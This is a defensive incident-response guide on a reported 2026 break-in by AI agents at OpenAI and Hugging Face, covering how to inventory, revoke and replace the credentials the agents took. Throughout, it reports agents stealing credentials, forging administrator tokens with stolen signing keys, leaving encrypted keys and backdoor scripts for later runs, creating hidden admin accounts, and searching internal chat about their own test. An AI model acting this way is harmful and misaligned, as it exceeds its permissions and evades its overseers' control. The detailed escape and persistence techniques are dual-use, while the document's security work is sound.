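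Critics object that these dates leave out the beginning of the agents' behaviour and the later break-in at OpenAI. The agreed questions also excluded the extent of the security compromise, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. Some critics conclude that the investigation was not truly independent and that serious incidents should lead to compulsory investigations.

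Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, and say that the report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to those conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They praise the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions while its own investigation was under way.

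OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to visit for two days. On 3 August, they proposed collecting a broader set of data but said they could proceed without it, and OpenAI chose not to provide it then because doing so would take substantial extra time. OpenAI changed course after sampling showed that the investigators had only about 30% of the relevant activity. The falsified tool calls came to light on the next visit. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but if it had ended on the original schedule, the published account would have missed most of the attack and the falsified tool calls, which were one of its most important findings.

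Their report is therefore good evidence of what agents on the main message board did from 7 to 13 July, but it does not independently confirm the extent of the break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. That is a useful check, but OpenAI chose the advisers, and outsiders cannot judge the work without seeing what CrowdStrike examined.

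Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access to its incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so researchers without such an agreement can check how the company interpreted the model's reasoning.

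## Listing the credentials the agent obtained

Once responders have a record they can trust, they use it to list every credential the agent could have obtained. Each credential may give access to a system that holds more, so missing one can leave several affected systems undiscovered. On 16 July, Hugging Face referred to "several credentials used by our services". The list in OpenAI's later report includes production database credentials, VPN and source-code keys, three types of messaging token and dozens of keys to other companies' services.

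### Where agents find credentials

An agent usually starts with credentials from its operator, such as the shared credential that OpenAI's agents used for Artifactory. Programs also receive credentials through environment variables, settings that the system passes to a program when it starts. Code running inside the program can normally read all of these variables. Other credentials are in configuration files, scripts, command histories or a running program's memory.

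A cloud provider's metadata service gives programs on a machine information about that machine, often including temporary credentials for its role. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as listing exposed metadata among its weaknesses, along with overly broad access and long-lived credentials. After the incident, Hugging Face blocked its containers from reaching the metadata service, according to noze.

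Many organisations keep credentials in a secret store, a central service that releases them to approved people and programs. Kubernetes has one built in. Using a secret store is safer than keeping credentials in scattered files, and the store can usually log each request, but one role with broad permissions can expose hundreds of secrets.

Agents can also get credentials from other runs or from the public internet. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. One gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data covering, by Ayrey's estimate, about 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey's company sells tools for finding exposed secrets, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but even a small fraction of that number would leave many for an agent to find. Responders can't list every exposed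 credential in advance, so they have to search the transcripts and network records for the ones the agent came across.

### The inventory procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every credential in the agent's environment, plus any it received from other runs or found online.
2. For each credential, list the systems it opens and what it allows there.
3. Add every credential that this access would let somebody read or create.
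4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds nothing new.

If *C* is the current list and *R*(*C*) is everything that somebody holding the whole list could read or create, each round replaces the list with:

**C ∪ R(C)**

The procedure eventually stops because the list can only grow and an organisation has a limited number of stored credentials. The ability to create new tokens counts as one item, because listing every token it could create would never end.

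Suppose an agent starts with two credentials, one for a package server and one for a storage bucket.

| Round | What the credentials open | New credentials found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not yet checked | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | The package server, whose settings contain a database password, and the bucket, which contains a cloud key | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | A database without secrets, and a secret store where the cloud key can read 12 of 30 secrets | 11, because the twelfth is the same database password | 15 |
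| 3 | A code repository, which needs both a VPN key and a source-code key from the secret store | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | Nothing that holds more credentials | 0 | 17 |

Neither the VPN key nor the source-code key opens the repository alone, so responders who checked each credential separately would have stopped at 15. At Hugging Face, for example, agents used VPN credentials to get past the network protections around its private code.

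In step 2, responders have to use the permissions a credential actually has, which may be wider than its owner intended. On 26 June, a flaw let agents turn the shared Artifactory credential into administrator access. When responders learn of such a flaw, they need to run the procedure again with the wider access.

A mistake in one account's permissions had an even larger effect at Hugging Face. Late on 11 July, agents took the credential for a connector that several internal clusters shared. According to noze, a setup error had given the connector's account administrator rights across those clusters. tl;dr sec says the credential gave agents those rights everywhere in one second.

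OpenAI describes narrower access. It says agents used the credential to list about 54 clusters and other destinations, and obtained administrator-equivalent access to an inventory of one cluster, which they could read but not change. Both accounts may be true, since an agent may not use every permission it has. The list of credentials should include all the permissions this one granted, with OpenAI's account as evidence of what the agents did with them.

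A round can take a long time. Agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, and if checking what each one opens took ten minutes, the next round would take one person about 160 hours. Responders can divide the work and start with credentials that open other secret stores or can create new credentials. Checking those first will reveal the largest additions sooner, though the order doesn't change the final list.

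### Marking what happened to each credential

The procedure lists every credential the agent could have obtained. Responders then mark each one with what the records show. A credential can have several marks, and responders should keep them all, because an agent may share a key without ever using it.

| Mark | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent's access allowed it to obtain the credential | Permissions at the time, and copies of the files and settings it could open |
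| Read | The agent received the credential's value | A secret store's access log, a token-issuing event, or the value in a transcript |
| Tested | The agent checked whether the credential worked | A login attempt, or a request asking which identity the credential belongs to |
| Used | The agent read or changed something with it | Requests under that credential, especially the first from an unfamiliar address |
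| Shared | The agent put it where other runs or outsiders could get it | Message boards, public repositories and outside storage accounts |

The security company Elastic has published detection rules that cover much of this evidence. They detect rapid reads of many secrets, new tokens for service accounts (accounts that programs use), a key used from an address for the first time, and one token used from several addresses. Elastic recommends combining signs of credential collection on a machine with the audit logs of the cluster and cloud provider. A sensor on the machine may show an agent opening a key file, but only the cloud log shows how the key was used afterwards. Elastic sells the product that runs these rules, and says they don't cover everything the agents tried.

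Unfamiliar addresses can help identify the agents' requests, but looking only for those addresses can miss others. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's own workers, so some of their requests came from machines that normally used the same credentials. According to noze, they also took on the identity of a worker machine and requested new service-account tokens. In the cluster's log, those requests would appear to come from the machine itself.

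Responders can match each token in use to the logged event that issued it. A token with no matching event may come from a system that does not log token issuance, or someone may have forged it with a stolen signing key. Responders also need to check how long each token lasts. On 9 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

Responders can find credentials in transcripts by searching for their exact values and for common formats, since many services begin all their keys with the same few characters. They should also search for the names agents gave to stolen material. Swarm traces found an agent that called server resources and credentials "LOOT". A plain search will miss encoded copies, and Swarm traces recovered scripts and other data in hundreds of encoding formats. Some of this data was encrypted with keys that appeared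 only in other chains of links, so responders need to collect data widely before deciding that a file contains no credentials.

Credentials the agent shared need their own "shared" mark because responders have to investigate the people who could have used them as well as the systems they open. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a temporary Amazon cloud credential that agents put in a public repository two to three hours after it was issued. It worked for roughly another three to four hours, and anyone who found it could have used it. The same repositories contained a database credential with no expiry date.

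### Why a missing log entry does not clear a secret

Reading an environment variable usually leaves no trace, and most systems don't log every time a program opens a file. Agents also got a Hugging Face worker to return a small piece of its memory. A request log might show that request, but not the passwords in the returned memory.

One log entry can also cover many secrets. Listing a Kubernetes cluster's secrets normally returns their values, whereas many cloud providers' secret stores return only names. The Kubernetes log entry for a list request may not name each secret, so a search for one secret's name could find nothing even though the agent had received its value. Responders need to know what each type of request returns, and to search for list requests as well as individual names.

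The same secret may be stored in several places. In the worked example, suppose the secret store has a complete log showing that the agent fetched four of the 12 secrets it could read, but not the database password. The password was also in the package server's settings, and nothing records whether the agent read those, so responders can't rule out that it obtained the password. They can rule out the other seven secrets only if the store held the only copies and the log covers every identity the agent could have used.

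Evidence left by the intruder also has gaps. HiddenLayer's files covered about eight and a half hours of the July attack, and the company could not decrypt a significant portion of what it had collected. It warns that events missing from its data may still have happened. A credential's absence from those files is therefore very weak evidence that the agents didn't take it.

### The credentials obtained in July 2026

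The table applies these marks to the main groups of credentials in the published accounts. A group is marked "used" if agents used at least one credential in it. The time listed for each group is the first recorded time that agents obtained or checked one of its credentials.

| Credentials | Where agents got them | Time (UTC) | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI gave it to them | Before the incident | Used |
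| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset | 10 July, 09:41 | Read, tested, shared, probably used |
| Hugging Face production and cloud credentials | A worker's environment variables | 11 July, 04:38 | Read, tested, used, shared |
| Source-code key | A cluster's secret store | 11 July, 19:32 | Read, probably used |
| VPN key | A cluster's secret store | 11 July, 20:18 | Read, used |
| Messaging tokens | Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 21:06 | Read, tested, used |
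| Secrets-management, identity and build-system tokens | OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | Read, tested, used |
| 956 stored secrets | OpenAI's secrets-management service | 19 July, 14:43 | Read |

Credentials found online, such as the 14 user tokens, can matter as much as stolen ones. OpenAI says agents used exposed user credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain further access, but it does not say how many of the 14 they used.

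Agents posted the production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face worker first returned its settings. An agent in another run later used a production token from the board to get cloud storage credentials, then reported that they worked and identified the bucket they opened. Anyone who examined only the run that first obtained the production token would have missed the bucket.

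The VPN key gave access to much more than the code repositories. noze reports that agents reached 181 devices enrolled in Hugging Face's private network. Responders should list all 181 under that key, then check each device's own records for agent activity. The messaging tokens also matter because employees sometimes send each other passwords. Swarm traces found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their test. Responders would need to check the messages the agents could read for credentials, as they would any file.

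Not every credential led to further access. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for one of Hugging Face's worker machines and used them to read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and wider lists. Those denials are good evidence of what the credentials allowed at that moment. They don't show that the secrets stayed safe, because other agents reached some of them with different credentials.

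HiddenLayer found a file with 55 sets of configuration data from a cluster, including settings that exposed how Hugging Face's automation service creates source-control tokens and what those tokens can do. A file that contains no working tokens can still point responders to a service that issues them. They should add that service to the inventory and check its log for tokens they can't account for.

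Inside OpenAI, agents took build-system tokens from the files of a compromised machine. These tokens normally let software test and deploy code automatically, so they may give access to many systems. OpenAI says agents also had tokens for its identity service and tested what access these gave to that service and to tools for setting up infrastructure. The 956 secrets included master keys for Artifactory.

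The 956 credentials also included those for the security monitoring tool's sensors, which could affect the investigation. OpenAI does not report that agents used them, but responders should find out whether these credentials allowed anyone to turn off sensors or change records. If so, responders should check the tool's later findings against another source.

### When many runs share a credential

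If 3,000 runs share a credential, a log entry that names it does not show which run used it, so responders have to narrow down the runs using other records.

Suppose Artifactory records a suspicious file at 14:20. The network address narrows the 3,000 runs to 50, all in containers on one machine. Four of their transcripts contain a command that wrote to Artifactory within a few minutes of 14:20, and one contains the file's name, so that run probably wrote the file. If its transcript were missing, responders would have to treat all 50 runs as candidates and include the credentials available to each in the inventory.

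This method may fail if the requests passed through a relay, because the log then shows only the relay's address. It also doesn't work for anonymous access. On 19 July, agents recovered signing-key material from parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in, so any record of those reads might not have named an account.

Stolen credentials can be even harder to trace, since legitimate programs may still be using them. After agents posted a production credential on the board, requests in Hugging Face's logs that used it could have come from its normal service, one agent or several agents. Responders can separate some requests by time, address and content, but they should record the rest as use by an unknown run. For example, one agent read ten protected rows of a dataset with a credential it had found on the board, and a log entry for that request would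 not have shown which agent had stolen the credential.

HiddenLayer had a similar problem and could not tell from the files it collected whether one agent had kept losing its memory or several had worked in parallel. The same method for logging in to a cluster appeared at least three times, and one attack ran against six containers within six minutes with identical results. Wijk and colleagues could use OpenAI's transcripts to link the work to individual agents. For example, they identified the agent that had posted the exposed user credentials.

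Responders can replace a stolen credential without knowing which run used it. They should still try to identify the run, because it may have collected other credentials, saved data somewhere else or passed the credential to another run. They should therefore keep a list of which runs held each credential and what happened to it.

### Credentials that belong to strangers

OpenAI could see in its transcripts that agents had checked the 14 user tokens, but not everything each token gave access to. Hugging Face could see the accounts' permissions and the requests made with the tokens. The users would know whether they had stored other passwords in their private repositories, and which changes they had made themselves. Steps 2 and 3 of the inventory therefore require help from the service and the owner.

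To find out what a stranger's token opens, responders can give its owner or the service a safe way to identify it, along with the times when the agents had it and any addresses they used. The owner can then compare those details with the account's history and report which systems the token could open. Responders should not log in with the token themselves, because that would be another unauthorised access and would add log entries that look like more activity by the intruder.

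Even with the owner's help, responders may not be able to attribute every request. The tokens were already public when the agents found them, so somebody else could have been using them too. A request from an unfamiliar address before 10 July probably came from another person, unless an earlier agent had also found the token. A later request is more likely to have come from the July agents if it matches a transcript or one of their known relays.

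The same problem applies to the dozens of outside services whose keys agents took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face owned or managed the keys, but the services may hold the only records of what anyone did with them. If a service no longer has those records, responders may never be able to show whether an agent used the key for that service.

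## Revoking credentials and confirming that they no longer work

Once responders have listed the credentials, they can start cutting off the agent's access. Deleting a key often isn't enough, because sessions started with the key may continue and some services accept a token until it expires. An agent that has taken a signing key can also make new tokens after responders revoke all the old ones.

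### Why access can outlast a deleted key

Many tokens are self-contained. Each includes the account's name, its permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature. A service that receives such a token checks the signature against the issuer's public key and reads everything else from the token. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the service does not check with the issuer again. If an administrator disables the account a minute after the token is issued, the service still accepts the token until it expires.

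Other services look up an account's current permissions at every request, which is much better for responders. A change still takes time to spread, because large cloud providers keep copies of their access rules in data centres around the world. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that changes are not always visible immediately.

In tests, revoked credentials kept working for anywhere from seconds to well over ten minutes, even within one company's services. The security firm Aikido deleted Google API keys (which programs use to call Google's services) and kept sending requests with them. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the keys typically worked for about 15 minutes after deletion. Google's service-account keys stopped working within seconds, according to daily.dev's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

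Even a short delay can matter, because a key that still works may be able to create another key. Aikido mentions an earlier case on AWS in which a few seconds were enough. Responders should therefore check what an old key did both before and after they deleted it.

### Calculating the remaining exposure

A stolen token stops working when it expires or when the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. If *L* is the time left before the token expires and *D* is the time the revocation needs to take effect, the remaining exposure is:

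**E = min(L, D)**

If an agent steals a 12-hour token one hour after it is issued, and responders revoke it two hours later, the token still has nine hours until it expires. How long the agent can keep using it after revocation depends on how the service checks it.

| How the service checks the token | Time for revocation to take effect | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up current permissions at every request | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
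| Receives a notice from the issuer | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Checks the signature, and updates its list of trusted keys every six hours | Up to 6 hours after the issuer removes the signing key | Up to 6 hours |
| Checks the signature, and the signing key stays trusted | Never | 9 hours |

If several services accept the same token, the exposure lasts until all of them reject it. Responders also have to examine everything done with the token since the theft. In the last row, that period covers the two hours before the revocation and the nine hours after it.

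The formula works only if the agent cannot exchange the token for a new one. Many systems issue a refresh token with each access token, and a program can use the refresh token to get another access token without logging in again. In those systems, revoking only the access token delays the agent by an hour at most.

### How the main platforms revoke access

The table gives typical lifetimes and delays. Organisations can change many of the lifetimes, so responders should check their own settings.

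| Credential | Lifetime | How responders end access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | Deny requests from sessions issued before a chosen time | Up to a few minutes |
| Microsoft Entra token, standard | About 1 hour | Disable the account and wait for the token to expire | Up to 1 hour |
| Microsoft Entra token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Disable the account, reset its password or revoke its sessions | Up to 15 minutes |
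| Google Cloud service-account token | 1 hour by default, up to 12 if the organisation allows it | Disable the service account or remove its permissions | About 2 minutes, sometimes longer |
| Kubernetes service-account token | Often 1 hour, but can be much longer | Delete the service account, or the group of containers that the token belongs to | Short within the cluster, but until expiry at services that check only the signature |
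| OAuth token | The issuer decides | Ask the issuer to revoke the token, or withdraw the permission behind it | Short at the issuer, but until expiry at services that check only the signature |

A temporary AWS credential stays valid after it is issued, but responders can block its use because AWS checks the role's permissions at every request. They add a rule that denies everything to sessions issued before a certain moment. AWS sets that moment about 30 seconds in the future, to catch any session that starts while the rule is still spreading. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* is therefore right in a sense that nobody can revoke a temporary credential, even though AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives working instructions for doing it.

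This rule cuts off every current user of the role, including legitimate programs, which then have to start new sessions. It doesn't apply to sessions that start later, so an agent that still has the key it used to take on the role can start another session and carry on. So can an agent that still controls a machine, because the cloud provider keeps giving that machine new credentials. Responders also have to take away the key or the machine.

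Responders can make the mistake of removing only the compromised user's key. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intrusions in which deactivating a user's key did not end the sessions that intruders had already created from it. CrowdStrike advises responders to attach an explicit deny-all rule to the compromised user.

According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, an operator can attach a "source identity" to a session when it starts. Nobody can change this label afterwards, and it stays with the session's user if they switch to another role. When thousands of agents share a role, giving each run its own label would let responders deny all permissions to one run without disturbing the others. Responders cannot add the labels after the incident has started.

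Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, relied for years on short token lifetimes. Its standard tokens last an hour, and Microsoft gives the example of a deleted account that could keep its access to Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, for up to an hour. The UK's Ministry of Justice does not let its teams extend the token lifetime. Its *Token Lifetime Policy* explains that if somebody stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not revoke the session until the token expired.

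Microsoft's newer system, continuous access evaluation, notifies participating services when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions. Microsoft says this usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because the services no longer rely on token expiry to end access, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours. That is a good tradeoff if the notices arrive, but a missed notice could leave a stolen token working for more than a day.

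Microsoft says the system does not support guest accounts, and a change to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. Responders should therefore revoke an account's sessions directly instead of removing the account from a group.

Agents often use service principals, which are Entra accounts for software. Microsoft announced instant revocation for their tokens in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Responders should test it. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an experiment in which revocation for a service principal did not work as Microsoft's documentation said it should.

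Google Cloud also checks permissions when a program uses a service-account token. Deleting the key behind a token does not cancel the token, so responders have to disable the account or remove its permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in about two minutes, but a change to group membership can take several minutes or even hours. Removing an account from a group also tends to take longer to take effect than adding one.

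Kubernetes has no command for revoking a single service-account token. Administrators can delete either the account, which cuts off every program that uses it, or the group of containers the token belongs to. The cluster then rejects the token, but an outside service that checks only the signature may still accept it. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that the tokens agents requested from Hugging Face's clusters were valid for 24 hours, so waiting for them to expire would have been a poor option.

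The OAuth standard lets people give one application limited access to their account on another service. This permission is called a grant, and an application may obtain many tokens under one grant. An internet standard, RFC 7009, defines how an application asks the issuer to revoke a token. If the application submits a refresh token, the issuer should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant where it can. If the application submits only an access token, the refresh token may still work.

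Florescu (2026), a developer whose GitHub repositories a worm had infected, describes a stolen token that still worked after the clean-up because individual tokens had been revoked but not the authorisation behind them. Responders should revoke the whole authorisation if they can. They should also be wary when the issuer reports success, since under RFC 7009 issuers do so even if the token they receive is invalid, for example because it was mistyped.

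RFC 7009 covers only the request to the issuer to revoke a token. The issuer needs a separate channel to warn other services, and the OpenID Foundation has published a standard for one, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. Microsoft built its own system on it. These warnings could greatly shorten the exposure when one token gives access to services at several companies, but only if each service receives and acts on them.

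### The signing keys stolen in July 2026

At 08:46 on 13 July, a week after OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, agents broke into the new copy, took its token-signing key and made themselves an administrator token. Half an hour later they were using a forged token to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions.

No administrator account had issued the token, so deleting accounts would not have stopped the agents from making another. OpenAI did not know the key had been stolen and left it in use. The agents had also stored an encrypted copy of the key in the openly readable part of Artifactory's cache, along with code for making tokens and what was needed to decrypt the key.

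On 19 July, agents in a separate test found this material. They ran on a different unreleased model, with different training in the later stages. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a program running in Artifactory, because they could make new administrator credentials at any time.

Six days had passed since the theft. Stopping every agent involved, or cutting off access to their model, would not have kept the second group out, because everything it needed was in the files. Removing every foothold from Artifactory would also have failed if responders had left the files in place and the key active. OpenAI also found that the key had been copied to an external site, so deleting the files in the cache would not have made the old key safe.

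The most reliable fix was to make Artifactory stop accepting the key. OpenAI does not say when it replaced the key, but on 20 July it blocked the research sandboxes from reaching Artifactory, and it later removed the program from that environment. An agent cannot use a forged token if it cannot reach any service that accepts it. This account of 19 July comes from OpenAI alone, because the period that METR and Redwood Research examined does not include that day.

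Agents also read a Hugging Face signing key from a cluster's secret store, and by 09:50 on 12 July they had a forged token that worked on the company's internal storage service. Later that day, they used a forged token to download the 731-megabyte private file.

Hugging Face replaced the key, but trackr.live warns that replacing a signing key does not revoke it. Services that check signatures keep their own copies of the issuer's list of trusted keys, and some update them only every few hours. Until a service drops the old key, it will accept any unexpired token signed with it. Expiry gives little protection because whoever forges a token can choose how long it lasts. In the formula, *L* could be years, so the exposure depends entirely on *D*.

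During a routine key change, issuers usually ask services to accept both the old and new keys for a while so that nobody's token suddenly fails. After a theft, this overlap gives the intruder more time. Responders should remove the old key at once, accept that legitimate users will have to log in again, and make each service reload its list of accepted keys.

Some organisations keep signing keys in special hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens but never releases the key. An intruder with the right permissions could still get tokens signed, but according to trackr.live, only until somebody removed those permissions. Responders would then have to deal with the tokens already signed, but would not have to worry about someone using a copy of the key later.

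### Which credentials to replace first

If someone with credential A could read or create credential B, responders should revoke A before replacing B. Otherwise the intruder can use A to get the new B.

In the earlier worked example, an agent had a cloud key that could read 12 secrets in a secret store. If responders cut off that key before replacing the secrets, they need to replace each secret only once, because the agent can't use the key to read the new values.

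Applied to a whole organisation, the rule gives this order:

1. Replace the signing keys, and secure the identity systems and their administrator accounts.
2. Replace the credentials that those systems issue or protect, starting with any that open a secret store.
3. End all the sessions that began with the old credentials.
4. Test that the old credentials fail.

Responders should revoke credentials before ending sessions, because an agent that loses its session can use the old key to start another. During an active intrusion, however, they should first deny access wherever they can, even if that ends the sessions for only a few minutes. They can then work through the list without an intruder in the system, and end the sessions again at the third step.

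Sometimes two credentials each give access to the other. For example, a build system's key might open the secret store, which holds the build system's key. Replacing the keys one at a time fails in either order, so responders have to block both systems and replace both keys before reconnecting either. They also need to install new keys on clean machines, because an agent that still controls a server can read any key put there. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced credentials, and OpenAI reinstalled its compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster. At the same time, responders have to remove any accounts the agents created, because those accounts have their own credentials.

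By this rule, the credentials that gave access to OpenAI's secrets-management service should come before the 956 secrets stored there. The Artifactory master keys among those secrets should also come near the top, because they protect other credentials.

### What went wrong in the Trivy case

An attack on Trivy in March 2026 shows what can happen when responders replace credentials too slowly or miss some. Trivy is a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for security flaws. In late February, attackers took a privileged access token from the system that automates Trivy's development. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

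Eighteen days later, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reports that they also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool to point to credential-stealing code. Automated systems that requested one of those versions could have run the attackers' code even if their owners had changed nothing.

Aqua Security (2026) says the replacement of credentials was incomplete and that the attackers kept some access through those that still worked. Mondoo gives a slightly different explanation. The team took a few days to revoke the credentials, so the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to copy the new secrets as the team created them.

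Mondoo says only that this could have happened, but both explanations support cutting off all the old access before creating anything new. A team that replaced every credential on its list could still have lost the new ones if it created them before cutting off all the old access.

The Trivy team knew about the theft and tried to fix it, whereas OpenAI did not know that somebody had taken its signing key. Taking the steps in a better order might have prevented Trivy's failure, but OpenAI would first have needed to discover the theft on 13 July.

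### Replacing everything or only what was exposed

Responders can replace only the credentials they know the agent took, or every credential it might have taken. Targeted replacement is quicker and causes fewer outages, but it depends on complete logs. If the harm from a stolen credential would be *H*, the cost of replacing it is *C* and the chance that the agent has it is *p*, replacement is worthwhile when:

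**p × H > C**

Suppose replacing a database password costs $500 in work and disruption, and an intruder with the password could do $1 million of damage. Replacing it makes sense if there is more than a 0.05% chance that the agent has it. Responders can rarely rule out exposure with that much confidence, so they should normally replace every credential the agent could have reached.

The formula is less helpful when the same few people have to replace hundreds of credentials. If 1% of replacements break something, replacing 956 secrets would cause about ten faults. If staff also overlook 1% of the secrets, about ten old ones will still work, and the attackers in the Trivy case needed a few at most. Rushing is likely to raise both numbers.

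A good compromise is to first replace the credentials the agent certainly took, then all the others it could have reached, following the order above within each group. Hugging Face's two rounds of replacement in July followed much the same pattern. A signing key or an identity administrator's password should go in the first group even if there is only a small chance the agent has it, because a wrong guess would undo all the later work.

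METR took this approach on a small scale after somebody stole a key for public AI models from a researcher's cloud machine in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) found no evidence that the intruder had taken any other credential, but it still replaced every credential on the machine, revoked all the researcher's access, and wiped the researcher's laptop after copying it for investigation. These precautions took little effort because only one machine was involved.

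Credentials that belong to users are harder to deal with. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which avoided breaking their programs but left the work to them. Many people probably ignore such advice. When Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, rechecked 10,616 pairs of AWS keys that had leaked publicly, 9,308 (88%) still worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026). Some owners may never have known about the leak, so this figure doesn't measure how people respond to a warning. It does suggest that a company should revoke the tokens itself when it has good evidence that an agent obtained them.

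### Testing that the old credential fails

Before revoking a credential, responders should save a copy in secure storage so that they can test it afterwards. The test should be a harmless request, such as asking which account the credential belongs to. They should also run the test before the revocation to check that it succeeds, because otherwise a failure afterwards could have some other cause.

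After the revocation, the old credential should fail and its replacement should work when both are tried from the same machine. If both fail, the cause may be a network fault. An invalid-credential error is good evidence that the revocation worked, but a permission error on one request may mean that the credential still works for others.

One failed request is not enough while a change is still spreading, because the next request may reach a server that has not received it. Suppose a tenth of a provider's servers still accept an old key and each request goes to a server at random. The chance that *n* requests in a row all fail is:

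**0.9ⁿ**

A single test would fail 90% of the time, and responders would wrongly conclude that the key no longer worked. The chance of this mistake falls below 5% after 29 failures in a row. Requests from one place often go to the same few servers, so responders should test from several regions. They should also keep testing for longer than the provider's usual delay. Aikido's method is a sensible model, since its researchers kept sending requests until none had succeeded for several minutes.

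Responders should test every service that accepted the credential. If it is a signing key, they can sign a harmless test token with it and confirm that each service rejects the token. They should record when they ran the tests and from which addresses, so that nobody later mistakes their requests for the intruder's. Any other attempt to use the old credential is worth investigating, because it means somebody still has a copy.

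This method is only for credentials the organisation owns. For others, responders should ask the owner about each credential separately and record when it stopped working. Willison, summarising OpenAI's Black Hat talk, writes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI asked about in July, but OpenAI's later report confirms this for only two.

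## What the agent may have left behind

Responders can stop every run and revoke every credential on their list and still leave the next agent a way in. An account the agent created has its own password, a scheduled job can run without a model, and a new agent can learn from a note that an earlier one left in a shared folder. Responders therefore search every system in the potential blast radius for footholds. They also look for evidence that somebody used each one, because a used account or plugin may lead to systems missing from the list.

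### Where footholds are and how to find them

Responders mostly compare what a system contains with what it should contain, using an approved list, settings kept in code or an old backup, and investigate every difference. The backup has to predate the agent's changes. Agents created administrator accounts on OpenAI's Artifactory server on 26 June, so a backup from 1 July would make those accounts look normal. The earliest known agent file on that server dates from 20 April, so a backup from before then would be safer.

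Responders reviewing accounts and roles need each account's permissions, creation date and creator, because its name may not show what it can do. OpenAI lists two administrator accounts that agents created nine minutes apart on 26 June, and only one had a name that suggested an administrator. Both existed only within Artifactory, and a company's central list of accounts often omits such local accounts. Responders should also look for legitimate accounts that have gained permissions.

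A plugin or scheduled job may do nothing for days. Agents downloaded a plugin to Artifactory late on 26 June, and the first use of a plugin that OpenAI confirmed came about 54 hours later. A check of running programs in between could have missed it, so responders should list everything installed or scheduled.

An altered image or package can keep its trusted name, so responders have to compare its fingerprint with one from the publisher or from a copy that the agent could not have changed.

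An agent may leave openings in the network, such as firewall rules, public addresses, relays and devices on a company's private network. On 12 July, agents enrolled an outside sandbox in Hugging Face's VPN. With many VPN products, cancelling the key that enrolled a device does not remove the device, so responders have to cancel the key and remove the device separately.

Some openings that an agent leaves behind use outgoing connections. Agents left a script on Hugging Face's workers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, so blocking incoming connections would not have stopped it. But a single worker running the script would make 17,280 checks a day, and responders can search network records for requests that regular.

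Copied data may still be inside the victim's systems. Agents uploaded a bundle of stolen source code to Hugging Face's cloud storage, and in OpenAI's cluster they copied a machine's disk. Responders should list new disks, snapshots, buckets and large archives, because deleting the container that used a copied disk may not delete the disk.

### OpenAI's clean-up

OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised plugins on 5 July. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts, shut down six pods (groups of containers in Kubernetes) and disabled 311 message repositories. Agents had also created public load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to internal machines.

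| What agents left | What would show that somebody used it | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 22 administrator accounts | Logins, and changes under each account's name | No breakdown of what each account did |
| 311 repositories | Reads and writes, matched to runs | Agents used them for messages |
| Six pods | Commands, network connections and attached disks | One agent-created pod opened the copied disk, but it may not be among the six |
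| Unauthorised plugins | A log of each time a plugin ran | Agents ran commands through plugins from 29 June |
| Public load balancers | Connections from outside addresses | They may have exposed a limited part of the research systems |
| A substituted container image | Downloads of its fingerprint, and containers started from it | No evidence that another workload fetched or ran it |

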